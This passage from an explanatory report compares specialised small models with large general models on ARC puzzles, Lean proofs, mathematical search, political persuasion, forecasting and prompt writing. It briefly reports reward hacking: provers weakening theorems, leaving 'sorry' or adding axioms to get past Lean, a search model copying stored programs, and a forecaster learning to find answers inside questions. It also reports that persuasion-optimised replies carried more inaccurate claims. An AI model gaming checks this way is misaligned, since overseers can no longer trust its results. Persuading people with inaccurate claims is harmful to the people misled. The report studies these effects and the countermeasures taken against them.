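Larger networks of this kind did better on ARC. Glass and colleagues cite scores of 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2 for the Universal Reasoning Model, which has twice as many layers as TRM and trains for twice as long. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.7% on the 2026 competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. This model has about eleven times as many parameters as TRM and scored more than four times as high.

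Even so, it was far behind the leaders. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private tasks, and four teams passed 85%. Frieder's entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), scored 87.2% on the public leaderboard with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight language model with 176 billion parameters. Frieder removed some of the model's experts and stored the rest at three bits per parameter so it could run offline on four modest GPUs. Several copies of the model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another copy reviews their answers.

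Competition entries can spend at most $50 on computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. (ARC-AGI-3 is a newer benchmark of interactive games.) With a budget like NVARC's, developers in 2026 could run a compressed large model far more accurate than any of the tiny networks.

### Where frontier models stand

General-purpose models now solve nearly all the tasks on both benchmarks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores from 2026:

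| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 94.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August | 87.5% | 42.4% |

Qwen3.8-27B has far fewer parameters than the 2025 model DeepSeek R1, but its ARC-AGI-1 score is nearly twice TRM's. So better training has made up for a large difference in size among language models too.

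The results table doesn't give costs. ARC Prize's leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, or at most about $83 per task over 120 tasks. The commercial models of December 2025 cost far less than that without a harness. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows that the final increase in reasoning effort can add little, with the model scoring 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at high effort and 90.4% at maximum effort.

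Frontier models have probably had some specialised practice as well. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. The model still matched the numbers to the correct ARC colours in its reasoning, so its training data probably included many ARC puzzles. ARC Prize couldn't tell whether Google had included them deliberately, or how much they had raised the score.

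## How far does specialised training go when a computer can check the answer?

The puzzle networks learned by comparing their answers with correct ones. In formal mathematics, a model can train even on problems that nobody has solved, because a proof checker can confirm a correct proof without an answer key. This makes formal proof one of the best settings for repeatedly training a model on one objective.

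### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a theorem is a line of code, and its proof is a series of instructions that Lean carries out and checks. Davis (2025), in *Gödel's Poetry*, gives the example that the sum of two even numbers is even:

∀ m n : ℕ, Even m → Even n → Even (m + n)

Here ∀ means "for all", ℕ is the set of natural numbers, and each arrow means "implies". In the proof, a is half of m and b is half of n, and Lean checks the algebra showing that a + b is half of m + n. If a step fails, Lean reports where it failed and what remained to be proved.

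A Lean proof can also have gaps, each marked with the keyword "sorry", and Lean checks everything around them. In another of Davis's examples, GPT-5 outlines a proof that there is always a larger prime number. A specialised prover then tries to fill in the outline's five steps, each marked "sorry", one at a time.

Lean suits iterative training. It checks every step, so a model can't earn a reward through faulty reasoning. Its error messages help a model repair a failed proof, and the gaps in a failed proof can become new training problems.

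But Lean can't check whether a theorem means what its author intended. Lin and colleagues checked a sample of unsolved problems from an older training set and found that over 80% were incorrect translations of the original mathematics. A model may also try to get around the check by weakening the theorem, leaving a "sorry" in place or adding a convenient axiom. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) prevent this by freezing the theorem and accepting only complete proofs that use approved axioms.

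### Training Goedel-Prover-V2

Lean's verdict on a whole proof is all or nothing, so a model learns little from problems that it never solves. For Goedel-Prover-V2, released in summer 2025, Lin and colleagues generated problems closer to the model's current ability. They did this in two ways:

- When the model failed to prove a theorem, a Lean command extracted the unproved steps from its attempt. Each step became a new and usually easier problem. Because a step in a failed proof may be false, they added its negation as well.
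- A general-purpose model, Qwen3-32B, wrote easier versions of unsolved problems and harder versions of solved ones. Another model, which Lin and colleagues had trained for this job, translated them into Lean. In a test on 300 competition problems, it translated 228 successfully, compared with 161 for an earlier model.

During reinforcement learning, they used only problems that the model solved at least once but in no more than 75% of its attempts.

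The models also learned to correct their own proofs. After a failed attempt, the model receives Lean's error messages and its own earlier reasoning, then writes a new version. Half of the reinforcement learning problems required a new proof, and the other half required a correction. With 32 attempts per problem, allowing up to two corrections raised the 8B model's score on MiniF2F from 84.6% to 86.7%, and the 32B model's from 88.1% to 90.4%. Corrections helped much less without the error messages. With up to five corrections and room for longer reasoning, the 32B model reached 92.7% in 32 attempts, slightly more than it achieved with 8,192 attempts and no corrections.

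Late in training, the models' proofs became less varied. Pass@1 kept rising while pass@32 fell, much as in the mathematics experiments of Yue and colleagues. Lin and colleagues countered this by averaging the parameters from before and after each stage of training:

final parameters = (1 − α) × parameters before + α × parameters after

α is a number between 0 and 1. Pass@32 was highest at an intermediate value, which kept some of the earlier model's variety. The averaged model is no larger, so it takes no more compute to run.

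### Scores and attempts

The 8B model's two-point lead over DeepSeek's 671B prover on MiniF2F is narrow. The 32B model's lead is clearer, especially on PutnamBench's harder problems:

| Model | MiniF2F, 32 attempts | PutnamBench problems solved, 32 attempts | PutnamBench problems solved, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 82.4% | 22 | 47 (1,024 attempts) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 84.6% | – | – |
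| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 88.1% | 43 | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B with corrections | 90.4% | 57 | 86 (184 attempts) |

Lin and colleagues highlight that their 32B model solved 86 problems while the 671B model solved 47, but the two models had different numbers of attempts. The 32B model made 184 attempts per problem, each with up to two corrections, so it wrote up to 552 proofs per problem, about half as many as the 671B model. When both models had 32 attempts and no corrections, the 32B model still solved almost twice as many problems.

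Because the 32B model is dense, though, it needs about 64 billion FLOP per token, only 14% less than the 74 billion of DeepSeek's 671B mixture of experts. If all 184 of its attempts reached the 40,000-token limit, they would take about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per problem. The 671B model's 1,024 attempts would take 5.1 × 10¹⁷ if they matched the average length of its MiniF2F proofs, and its PutnamBench proofs were probably longer. The 32B model may therefore have solved nearly twice as many problems with about the same inference compute. Specialised training made up for a 21-fold difference in parameters here, although the larger prover is also a specialist, as it was in the comparison with the 8B model.

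### General-purpose models in a harness

In June 2026, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, tested whether a general-purpose model could do without this specialised training. Their harness, LEAP, uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and works in four steps:

1. The model writes an informal proof, translates it into Lean and revises it in response to error messages.
2. If this fails, the model plans a set of smaller theorems, called lemmas, and writes a Lean proof that assumes them. Only the lemmas may contain "sorry".
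3. Lean checks that the lemmas imply the theorem, and a separate call to the model judges whether they make the problem easier.
4. LEAP repeats the process for each lemma and stores its results in a shared graph, so that other parts of the proof can reuse them.

The judgement in step 3 is needed because a plan can be logically valid and still make no progress. Without this judgement, LEAP failed in all eight runs on the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam competition. In one of these runs, it reduced a theorem to a lemma, and then the lemma to the original theorem. With the judgement, LEAP solved the problem in two runs.

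Kung and colleagues compared LEAP with several other systems. Hilbert combines Goedel-Prover-V2-32B with a general-purpose model, which was Gemini 3.1 Pro in this comparison. Aristotle, a proprietary system with specialised proving components, reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) presents a general-purpose coding agent that uses Lean as a tool and normally runs on Claude Opus 4.5.

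The comparison used the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, on which the median human score was 2 out of 120, and Lean-IMO-Bench, a new set of 60 olympiad-style problems.

| System | Specialised for proof? | Putnam 2025, of 12 | Lean-IMO-Bench, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, 128 attempts | Yes | 0 | 3 (5%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 128 attempts | No | 0 | 7 (12%) |
| Hilbert | Partly | 4 | 13 (22%) |
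| Aristotle | Partly | 9 | 29 (48%) |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | No | 12 | 36 (60%) |
| LEAP | No | 12 | 42 (70%) |

Kung and colleagues write that LEAP raised general-purpose models from "under 10%" to 70% on Lean-IMO-Bench. In their detailed results, Gemini without LEAP did slightly better than that baseline, solving 7 of 60 problems with 128 attempts, although only about 2.4% of individual attempts succeeded. Twelve of LEAP's 18 failures were in geometry, which is hard to express in Lean, and the other six were among the harder combinatorics problems.

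The harnessed systems had two runs per problem on Lean-IMO-Bench, and each run can involve many calls to a model, so the numbers of attempts aren't comparable. But LEAP's advantage probably doesn't come just from generating more text. LEAP used about 2.3 million tokens per Putnam problem, while 128 attempts at Lin and colleagues' limit of 30,000 tokens each could use up to 3.8 million.

The general-purpose model also made better use of feedback. On the easier half of Lean-IMO-Bench, Kung and colleagues gave each model one attempt and up to 20 revisions. Gemini solved 11 of the 30 problems this way, but only 6 when given 128 separate attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 2 with revisions and 3 with separate attempts. A difference of one problem means little, but the specialist clearly didn't gain as Gemini did. Its training had included correcting proofs, but Lin and colleagues normally allowed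 only two corrections, so a conversation of 20 revisions was unlike what it had been trained on.

Numina-Lean-Agent shows that LEAP's design isn't essential for a perfect Putnam score. It took 3,889 minutes in total, more than half of them on one problem, compared with 822 for LEAP.

By October 2026, Ganguly and colleagues had solved 669 of PutnamBench's 672 problems by running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, without further training, in a harness called EasyProver. The system also solved all 12 Putnam 2025 problems and all six from the 2026 IMO. EasyProver lets an agent delegate parts of a proof to copies of itself, each with its own workspace, and the hardest proofs used more than 300 copies.

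Fable 5 may have seen informal solutions to some of these problems in training. To test on new material, Ganguly and colleagues generated statements about whether programs behave correctly, and EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 within 30 minutes each. They didn't run Fable 5 without the harness, so the results don't show how much the model and the harness each contributed.

### Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

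On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge published millions of lines of Lean code and that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. No person could check a proof of that length by reading it, but Lean can check every step.

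Little is known about how specialised the model was. Harrison Dupré doesn't identify the version of Claude or describe its training. The closest evidence comes from another Anthropic project, which translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Anthropic describes the model it used as a general-purpose internal research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. A team of agents in a harness finished in just under two weeks and wrote about six billion tokens. But they were following a known proof, which is a different task from finding a new one.

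A general-purpose model can still have had a great deal of mathematical training. Many developers train such models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and they rarely publish how much of this training they do. The Riemann proof therefore can't settle whether specialised training is necessary, but it does show what a frontier model, a mathematician's guidance and a proof checker can achieve together.

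### Training on one open problem

A developer can specialise a model even further by training it on a single unsolved problem. The model doesn't have to be good at anything else, and the developer can discard it once it has found a solution.

The method needs a problem whose solutions a program can score. One example is Paul Erdős's minimum overlap problem from 1955. The task is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups, A and B. Each whole number k has a count, which is the number of pairs in which a number from A exceeds a number from B by exactly k. The score is the largest of these counts, and lower is better. As n grows, the lowest achievable score, divided by n, approaches a constant. Mathematicians had shown that this constant lies between 0.379005 and 0.380927. A better way of splitting the numbers lowers the upper limit, and a short program can verify the improvement.

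Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve worked on such problems in 2025 without training a model on them. It keeps a database of programs that produce solutions, prompts Gemini models to improve the best programs, scores the results and adds them to the database. The models' parameters never change, so they can learn from earlier attempts only through the prompt.

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) added reinforcement learning to this kind of search. At each step, one 8-billion-parameter model writes 16 revisions of each of 32 programs from the database. The harness scores all 512, and GRPO updates the model. A penalty discourages the model from copying a program already in the database, which would otherwise be an easy way to get a high score.

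One task was to place 26 circles in a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ThetaEvolve reached 2.635983, compared with 2.635863 for the first version of AlphaEvolve. A later version of AlphaEvolve matched ThetaEvolve's result to six decimal places. On another problem, the first autocorrelation inequality, ThetaEvolve improved AlphaEvolve's bound from 1.50316 to 1.50313, but it started from AlphaEvolve's solution.

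Training contributed little to the circle-packing record. Without it, the same 8B model reached 2.6359834 in 100 steps, which already beat the first AlphaEvolve. With training, it reached 2.6359857 in 65 steps. Training helped Wang and colleagues' 1.5B model much more, raising its best result from 2.25 to 2.52, even though the untrained model had three times as many steps. Both results were still well below the 8B model's.

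### Looking for one best solution

Ordinary reinforcement learning improves the average attempt, but a researcher with an open problem needs only one exceptional attempt. Suppose a safe strategy always scores 0.8, while a risky one scores 1.0 a tenth of the time and 0.5 otherwise. The risky strategy has a lower average, 0.55, but 20 attempts with it have an 88% chance of producing at least one 1.0.

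Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, designed a method called TTT-Discover for this situation. It replaces the average reward with

objective = log(average of e^(β × reward))

When β is small, maximising this is almost the same as maximising the average. As β grows, the best attempts dominate. An attempt's advantage, leaving aside a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, is

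advantage = e^(β × reward) ÷ (group average of e^(β × reward)) − 1

For three attempts with rewards of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, GRPO and this formula with β = 20 give:

| Reward | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage with β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.39 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 | +0.46 | −0.64 |
| 1.0 | +0.93 | +1.64 |

GRPO makes the second-best attempt more likely because its score is above average, whereas TTT-Discover's objective makes it less likely and concentrates on the best one. If the objective's parameter β is too large, early training is unstable, but if it is too small, there is almost no signal later, when the attempts have similar scores. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts β during training.

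The method also starts most attempts from earlier solutions. It chooses them by the best result each has led to, rather than the average, and gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. Each training run has 50 steps of 512 attempts and costs around $500, or about 2 cents per attempt. They compared a run with the same number of independent attempts (25,600) by the model without this training.

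| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | 25,600 attempts, no training | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 (AlphaEvolve) | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 (ThetaEvolve) | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 (AlphaEvolve) | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
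| GPU program for matrix operations, H100 (microseconds) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |

TTT-Discover beat AlphaEvolve on two of the three mathematical problems. The untrained model also beat AlphaEvolve on minimum overlap, so AlphaEvolve's older Gemini 2.0 models may explain part of the difference. The result on the first autocorrelation problem is stronger evidence for the method, since the untrained model didn't match the best human result and TTT-Discover started from scratch.

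The method also produced scores that would have won two past programming contests and a better algorithm for removing noise from gene-activity data. It didn't beat the best human entry on a second GPU task, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues had to train it on a different type of chip from the competition's.

TTT-Discover can't yet search for Lean proofs directly, because it needs scores that improve gradually and Lean only accepts or rejects a proof. AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 IMO, avoids this problem by generating easier variants of the theorem and training on those first. Lin and colleagues similarly turned failed proofs into easier problems.

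### Separating training, harness and base model

Some of these studies changed one part of a system while keeping the rest the same, or nearly so:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harness: none, Numina's, LEAP | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12%, 33% and 70% of Lean-IMO-Bench |
| Base model: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 with Gemini's advice | Numina's harness | 33% and 60% of Lean-IMO-Bench |
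| Base model: Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-120b | TTT-Discover | Overlap bounds of 0.380932 and 0.380876 |
| Reuse of earlier solutions: without, with | gpt-oss-120b, untrained | GPU program takes 5,352 and 2,061 microseconds |
| Training: without, with | gpt-oss-120b, with reuse | GPU program takes 2,061 and 1,203 microseconds |

Each of the three can make a large difference. In the Lean comparison, the harness raised Gemini's score more than switching to Claude raised Numina's. But Kung and colleagues designed LEAP around Gemini and had to adapt Numina's harness to it, which may have put Numina at a disadvantage. LEAP's harness includes a shared memory that lets it reuse lemmas across different parts of a proof. When Kung and colleagues turned off this reuse, it solved 34 problems instead of 42.

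The GPU results show that training and the harness depend on each other. Training without reusing earlier solutions gave a time of 5,274 microseconds, hardly better than the 5,352 microseconds with neither training nor reuse. Reuse let the model build on partial progress, so its later attempts were worth learning from. Wang and colleagues saw the same dependence in circle packing, where a model that always trained from the initial program did worse than an untrained model with access to the database.

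The choice of objective mattered just as much. With reuse, ordinary training on the average reward reached only 1,986 microseconds, slightly better than no training. Changing the objective cut the time to 1,203 microseconds, faster than the best human program. Each figure is the best result from a single run, so small differences may be luck.

In *PACEvolve++*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) train a small specialist advisor, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, to propose ideas and choose which to try, while a large general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes the code. When a small model does both jobs, a programming mistake can give a good idea a low score, and training then discourages that idea.

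Yan and colleagues' tasks were balancing the load between GPUs, recommending videos and predicting the effects of protein mutations. Testing one idea can take many minutes, so 512 attempts per step is impractical. With fewer attempts, they use a different objective. Early in the search, they reward ideas that are better than average, then gradually shift to rewarding an idea only for how much it raises the best score among a small set of attempts.

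On load balancing, the trained advisor and the same harness without training reached nearly the same, almost optimal score, but the trained version needed half as many attempts. On the other two tasks, training led to better final results. Yan and colleagues also trained the same advisor with the objectives from ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover, and both did worse than the team's own method. TTT-Discover's objective was the least stable, probably because a few unusually high scores have too much influence in a small group of attempts.

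## Does it also work for persuasion, forecasting and other skills without an answer key?

A program can check a proof, but it can't check whether an argument will change someone's mind. To train a persuasive model, a developer has to measure its effect on people or train a second model to predict that effect. Forecasts eventually get a definite answer, but it may take months. Researchers have still improved small models at both skills, although the best-known persuasion result relied partly on a large model.

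### Persuasion: model size against training

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) directly compared the effects of model size and specialised training. Researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, involving 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

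Participants first rated their agreement with three statements about an issue on a scale from 0 to 100. A model then tried to persuade them of a particular stance in a text conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and they rated the statements again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 9 percentage points means that their average rating was 9 points higher than the control group's, not that 9% of people changed sides.

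Hackenburg and colleagues measured model scale by pretraining compute. Across all the models, ten times as much compute added 1.59 points of persuasion. The gain was 1.83 points among open-weight models that they had given identical conversational training, which is the cleanest estimate. Among models that had their developers' own training, scale had no reliable effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute.

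They then tried two kinds of specialised training. Fine-tuning models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment added only 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The other method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the participant's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

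The reward model increased the persuasive effect of two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B, by an average of 2.32 points. On the trend of 1.83 points per tenfold increase in pretraining compute, the same gain would require about 19 times as much compute. The 8B model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The trend predicts a similar gain, about 3 points, from the fiftyfold difference in compute between the 8B and 405B models.

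But the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the 8B model didn't match GPT-4o on its own. The reward model only selected from replies that the small model could already write. It didn't change the small model's parameters, and the method that did hardly helped. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) wrote in a press release, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, that fine-tuning can make very small models as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a small model can match a large one when a specialised large model chooses its replies. Selecting from several replies also needs more inference compute. Writing 12 replies with an 8B model takes as much arithmetic as writing one with a dense 96B model, and the reward model must then score them.

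### Why the larger models gained less

The reward model added only 0.63 points on average to models that already had their developers' own training, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves less to choose between. A standard statistical approximation shows why this matters:

gain from choosing ≈ r × s × m

Here s is the standard deviation of the replies' true persuasiveness, and r is the correlation between true persuasiveness and the reward model's scores. The last term, m, is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the best of k random draws from a normal distribution is expected to fall. It is 1.63 for 12 replies and 1.87 for 20. Going from 12 replies to 20 therefore increases the gain by only about 15%, while halving the variation between replies halves it.

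### The cost in accuracy

The reward model predicted changes in opinion, not whether claims were true, and using it reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but barely changed persuasiveness. In the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

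False claims don't seem to be more persuasive in themselves. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the 405B model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't become more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points of persuasion. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would explain only about 0.35 points of its 2.32-point effect, so it probably selected for other qualities as well.

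By 2026, frontier models were out-persuading skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The models' average effect was 13.9 points, and in the first experiment they beat the debaters by 4.6 points. When the researchers limited a model to human writing speed and message length, it lost its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching. Among participants who returned about ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

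These experiments used different issues and a different control group from the earlier ones, so the 13.9 points can't be compared directly with the small model's 9. But they suggest that limited factual knowledge may hold a small model back less in persuasion than in an exam. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

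### Forecasting real events

A forecasting model gives a probability that an event will happen. Developers usually score it with the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. A model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability. For example, if an event has a 70% chance, forecasting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while forecasting 100% gives 0.30.

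Developers can train a model on forecasting questions that have already resolved, so they don't have to wait for new events. The outcomes must have come after the model's pretraining data ended. Developers give the model only information from before a chosen date, then reward its forecast according to the known outcome.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, and about 100,000 generated questions. They then tested it on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. With seven forecasts combined per question, the model scored 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market's own prices. Another version, trained with a modified form of GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, scored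 0.192, but its lead over o1 wasn't statistically significant.

Yes-or-no questions are noisy for training, because a model can easily be right for the wrong reasons. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, instead had language models turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. They trained Qwen3-8B on questions up to April 2025 and called the result OpenForecaster. Each answer came with a probability q, and they scored it with a version of the Brier score in which higher is better:

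- a correct answer scores 1 − (1 − q)²
- a wrong answer scores −q²

On 302 questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster scored better than gpt-oss-120b, which has about 15 times as many parameters. It named the right answer more often than Qwen3-235B, but less often than several other models. All the models received the same news extracts, so the test didn't measure how well they find evidence.

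Two papers from October 2026 trained models to search for evidence as well as forecast. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, to forecast the same events on several dates as more news appeared. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that uses 3 billion parameters per token. The table compares these models with the one from Turtel and colleagues. AlphaBet's score adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so it is on a different scale.

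| | 14B model | AlphaBet | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 1,265 from Polymarket | 230 events, March–May 2026 | 265 from Polymarket, after the base model's 2026 release |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.25 | 0.771 | 0.25 |
| Trained model | 0.190 | 0.626 | 0.254 |
| Frontier model | 0.202 (o1) | 0.624 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 0.256 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Market price | 0.151 | – | 0.189 |

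Afifi and colleagues' model and Claude Opus 4.5 both did slightly worse than a forecaster who always answers 50%. Afifi and colleagues present their model as ahead of every frontier model they tested, but its lead over Claude was 0.002, which is very small for 265 questions. Its clearer advantage is cost, at about 1 cent per question compared with 24 cents for Claude. They excluded questions on which the market was nearly certain and hid the market price from the models. When they showed the price, every model's forecasts moved close to it, and none reliably beat it.

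AlphaBet is stronger evidence that training works. GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.731 before training, so training closed almost the whole gap to Claude Sonnet 4.6. On FutureX, another set of questions from the same months, training improved its score from 0.612 to 0.528, compared with Claude's 0.497.

To find out what had improved, Ye and colleagues gave several models the articles that the trained and untrained versions had found. Each model scored only 0.011 to 0.016 better with the trained version's articles than with the untrained version's. When both versions used the same articles, the trained one won by about 0.06, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into better probabilities. Ye and colleagues also tried OpenForecaster's training method on the same base model. It helped on FutureX but made the Brier score worse on their main test, possibly because that method trains on evidence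 someone else has already collected.

### Where frontier forecasters stand

The best AI forecasters of 2026 are mostly large models in a harness. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a typical one as a frontier model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, guided through a long research process. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI systems with a team of ten professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a lead that wasn't statistically significant. A year earlier, they had led by 20 points.

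Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) estimates that general-purpose models were about six months behind specialised forecasting systems in November. Those systems usually contain a frontier model, so their lead is better evidence about the value of a harness than about small trained models.

### Writing prompts for another model

Prompt writing has no answer key either, since many different prompts can work. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to write prompts for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They showed the smaller model ten of gpt-oss-20b's answers, marked right or wrong, and asked it for a prompt that would fix the mistakes. They then ran gpt-oss-20b on the same ten questions with the new prompt and used its accuracy as the smaller model's reward.

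Singhal and colleagues trained a separate advisor for each of three benchmarks: Enigmata (puzzles), BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning problems) and PlanBench (block-stacking plans). None of the advisors trained on JustLogic, which tests deduction. The first two rows show how much each model improved an existing prompt, in percentage points. The other rows show gpt-oss-20b's accuracy with a prompt written from scratch.

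| | Trained 9B advisor | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata, gain from revision | +9.6 | +2.8 | +2.0 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, gain from revision | +4.7 | +4.4 | +4.2 |
| Enigmata, new prompt | 51.6% | 44.8% | 41.4% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, new prompt | 27.5% | 23.0% | 22.2% |
| PlanBench, new prompt | 46.6% | 43.5% | 58.1% |
| JustLogic, new prompt | 53.0–54.4% | 59.6% | 55.4% |

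The large lead on Enigmata is impressive because the advisor was trained only to write new prompts, not to revise old ones. But each advisor had trained on the results of up to 12,800 prompts on its own benchmark, while the frontier models had only the ten examples. The Enigmata advisor's skill was also partly specific to the model it wrote for. Its prompts raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family, by 12.3 points, but lowered that of Claude Haiku 4.5 by 1.7.

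RLPE shows that a skill can lack an answer key and still have a reliable reward. Nobody needs to judge the prompt itself, because a program can check the answers the prompt produces. A prompt meant to produce tactful or persuasive writing would need a reward model or human judges.

### How a learned or delayed reward limits training

Training tends to exploit errors in a reward, even slight ones. Choosing the best of 12 replies already favours those that the reward model overrates, but the damage is limited because choosing doesn't change what the small model writes. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model could do much more damage, since each round would make overrated replies more common.

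A reward based on real outcomes can still be flawed. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded their model only for its Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a correct but uncertain guess earned very little reward. Adding a reward for accuracy reduced this to about 4%. Before editing, over 40% of their selected questions also contained the answer. Training on the unedited questions made forecasts worse, probably because the model learned to look for the answer in the question.

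Standard GRPO has a subtler problem in forecasting, because the standard deviation it divides by depends on the outcome. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and a model's attempts all give forecasts close to 90%. The attempts' scores differ from one another about nine times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does, but dividing by the standard deviation removes most of that gap. Training then gives too little weight to the rare cases where the event doesn't happen, and pushes the forecast towards about 99%, according to the formula that Ye and colleagues derive.

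Turtel and colleagues saw this overconfidence in practice. With standard GRPO, 39% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% without the division. But without it, some answers switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish, so they added penalties to discourage this.

Forecasts can't be scored until the outcome is known, which limits the supply of training questions. Using past events avoids the wait, but each new base model has usually been trained on more recent news, so older questions lose their value. Turtel and colleagues also found that training on the questions more than once led to severe overfitting, because the model learned the outcomes. In mathematics, by contrast, Tan and colleagues could repeat problems up to 25 times with little loss. Ye and colleagues turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks by asking for forecasts of the same event on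 several dates.

In persuasion, the main constraint is the cost of human data. The 56,283 conversations behind the reward model lasted about nine minutes each, or roughly 8,400 hours of participants' time in total. By contrast, a program scored all of the roughly 1.2 million attempts by Chen and colleagues' mathematics model. Holding 1.2 million nine-minute conversations would take 180,000 hours and cost about £2.2 million at £12 an hour, the rate Hackenburg and colleagues paid ordinary people to act as persuaders in the newer study. A reward model avoids most of this expense, but its predictions may become less reliable as training changes how the persuader writes, and checking them takes new conversations with people.

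## What makes comparisons between small and large models misleading?

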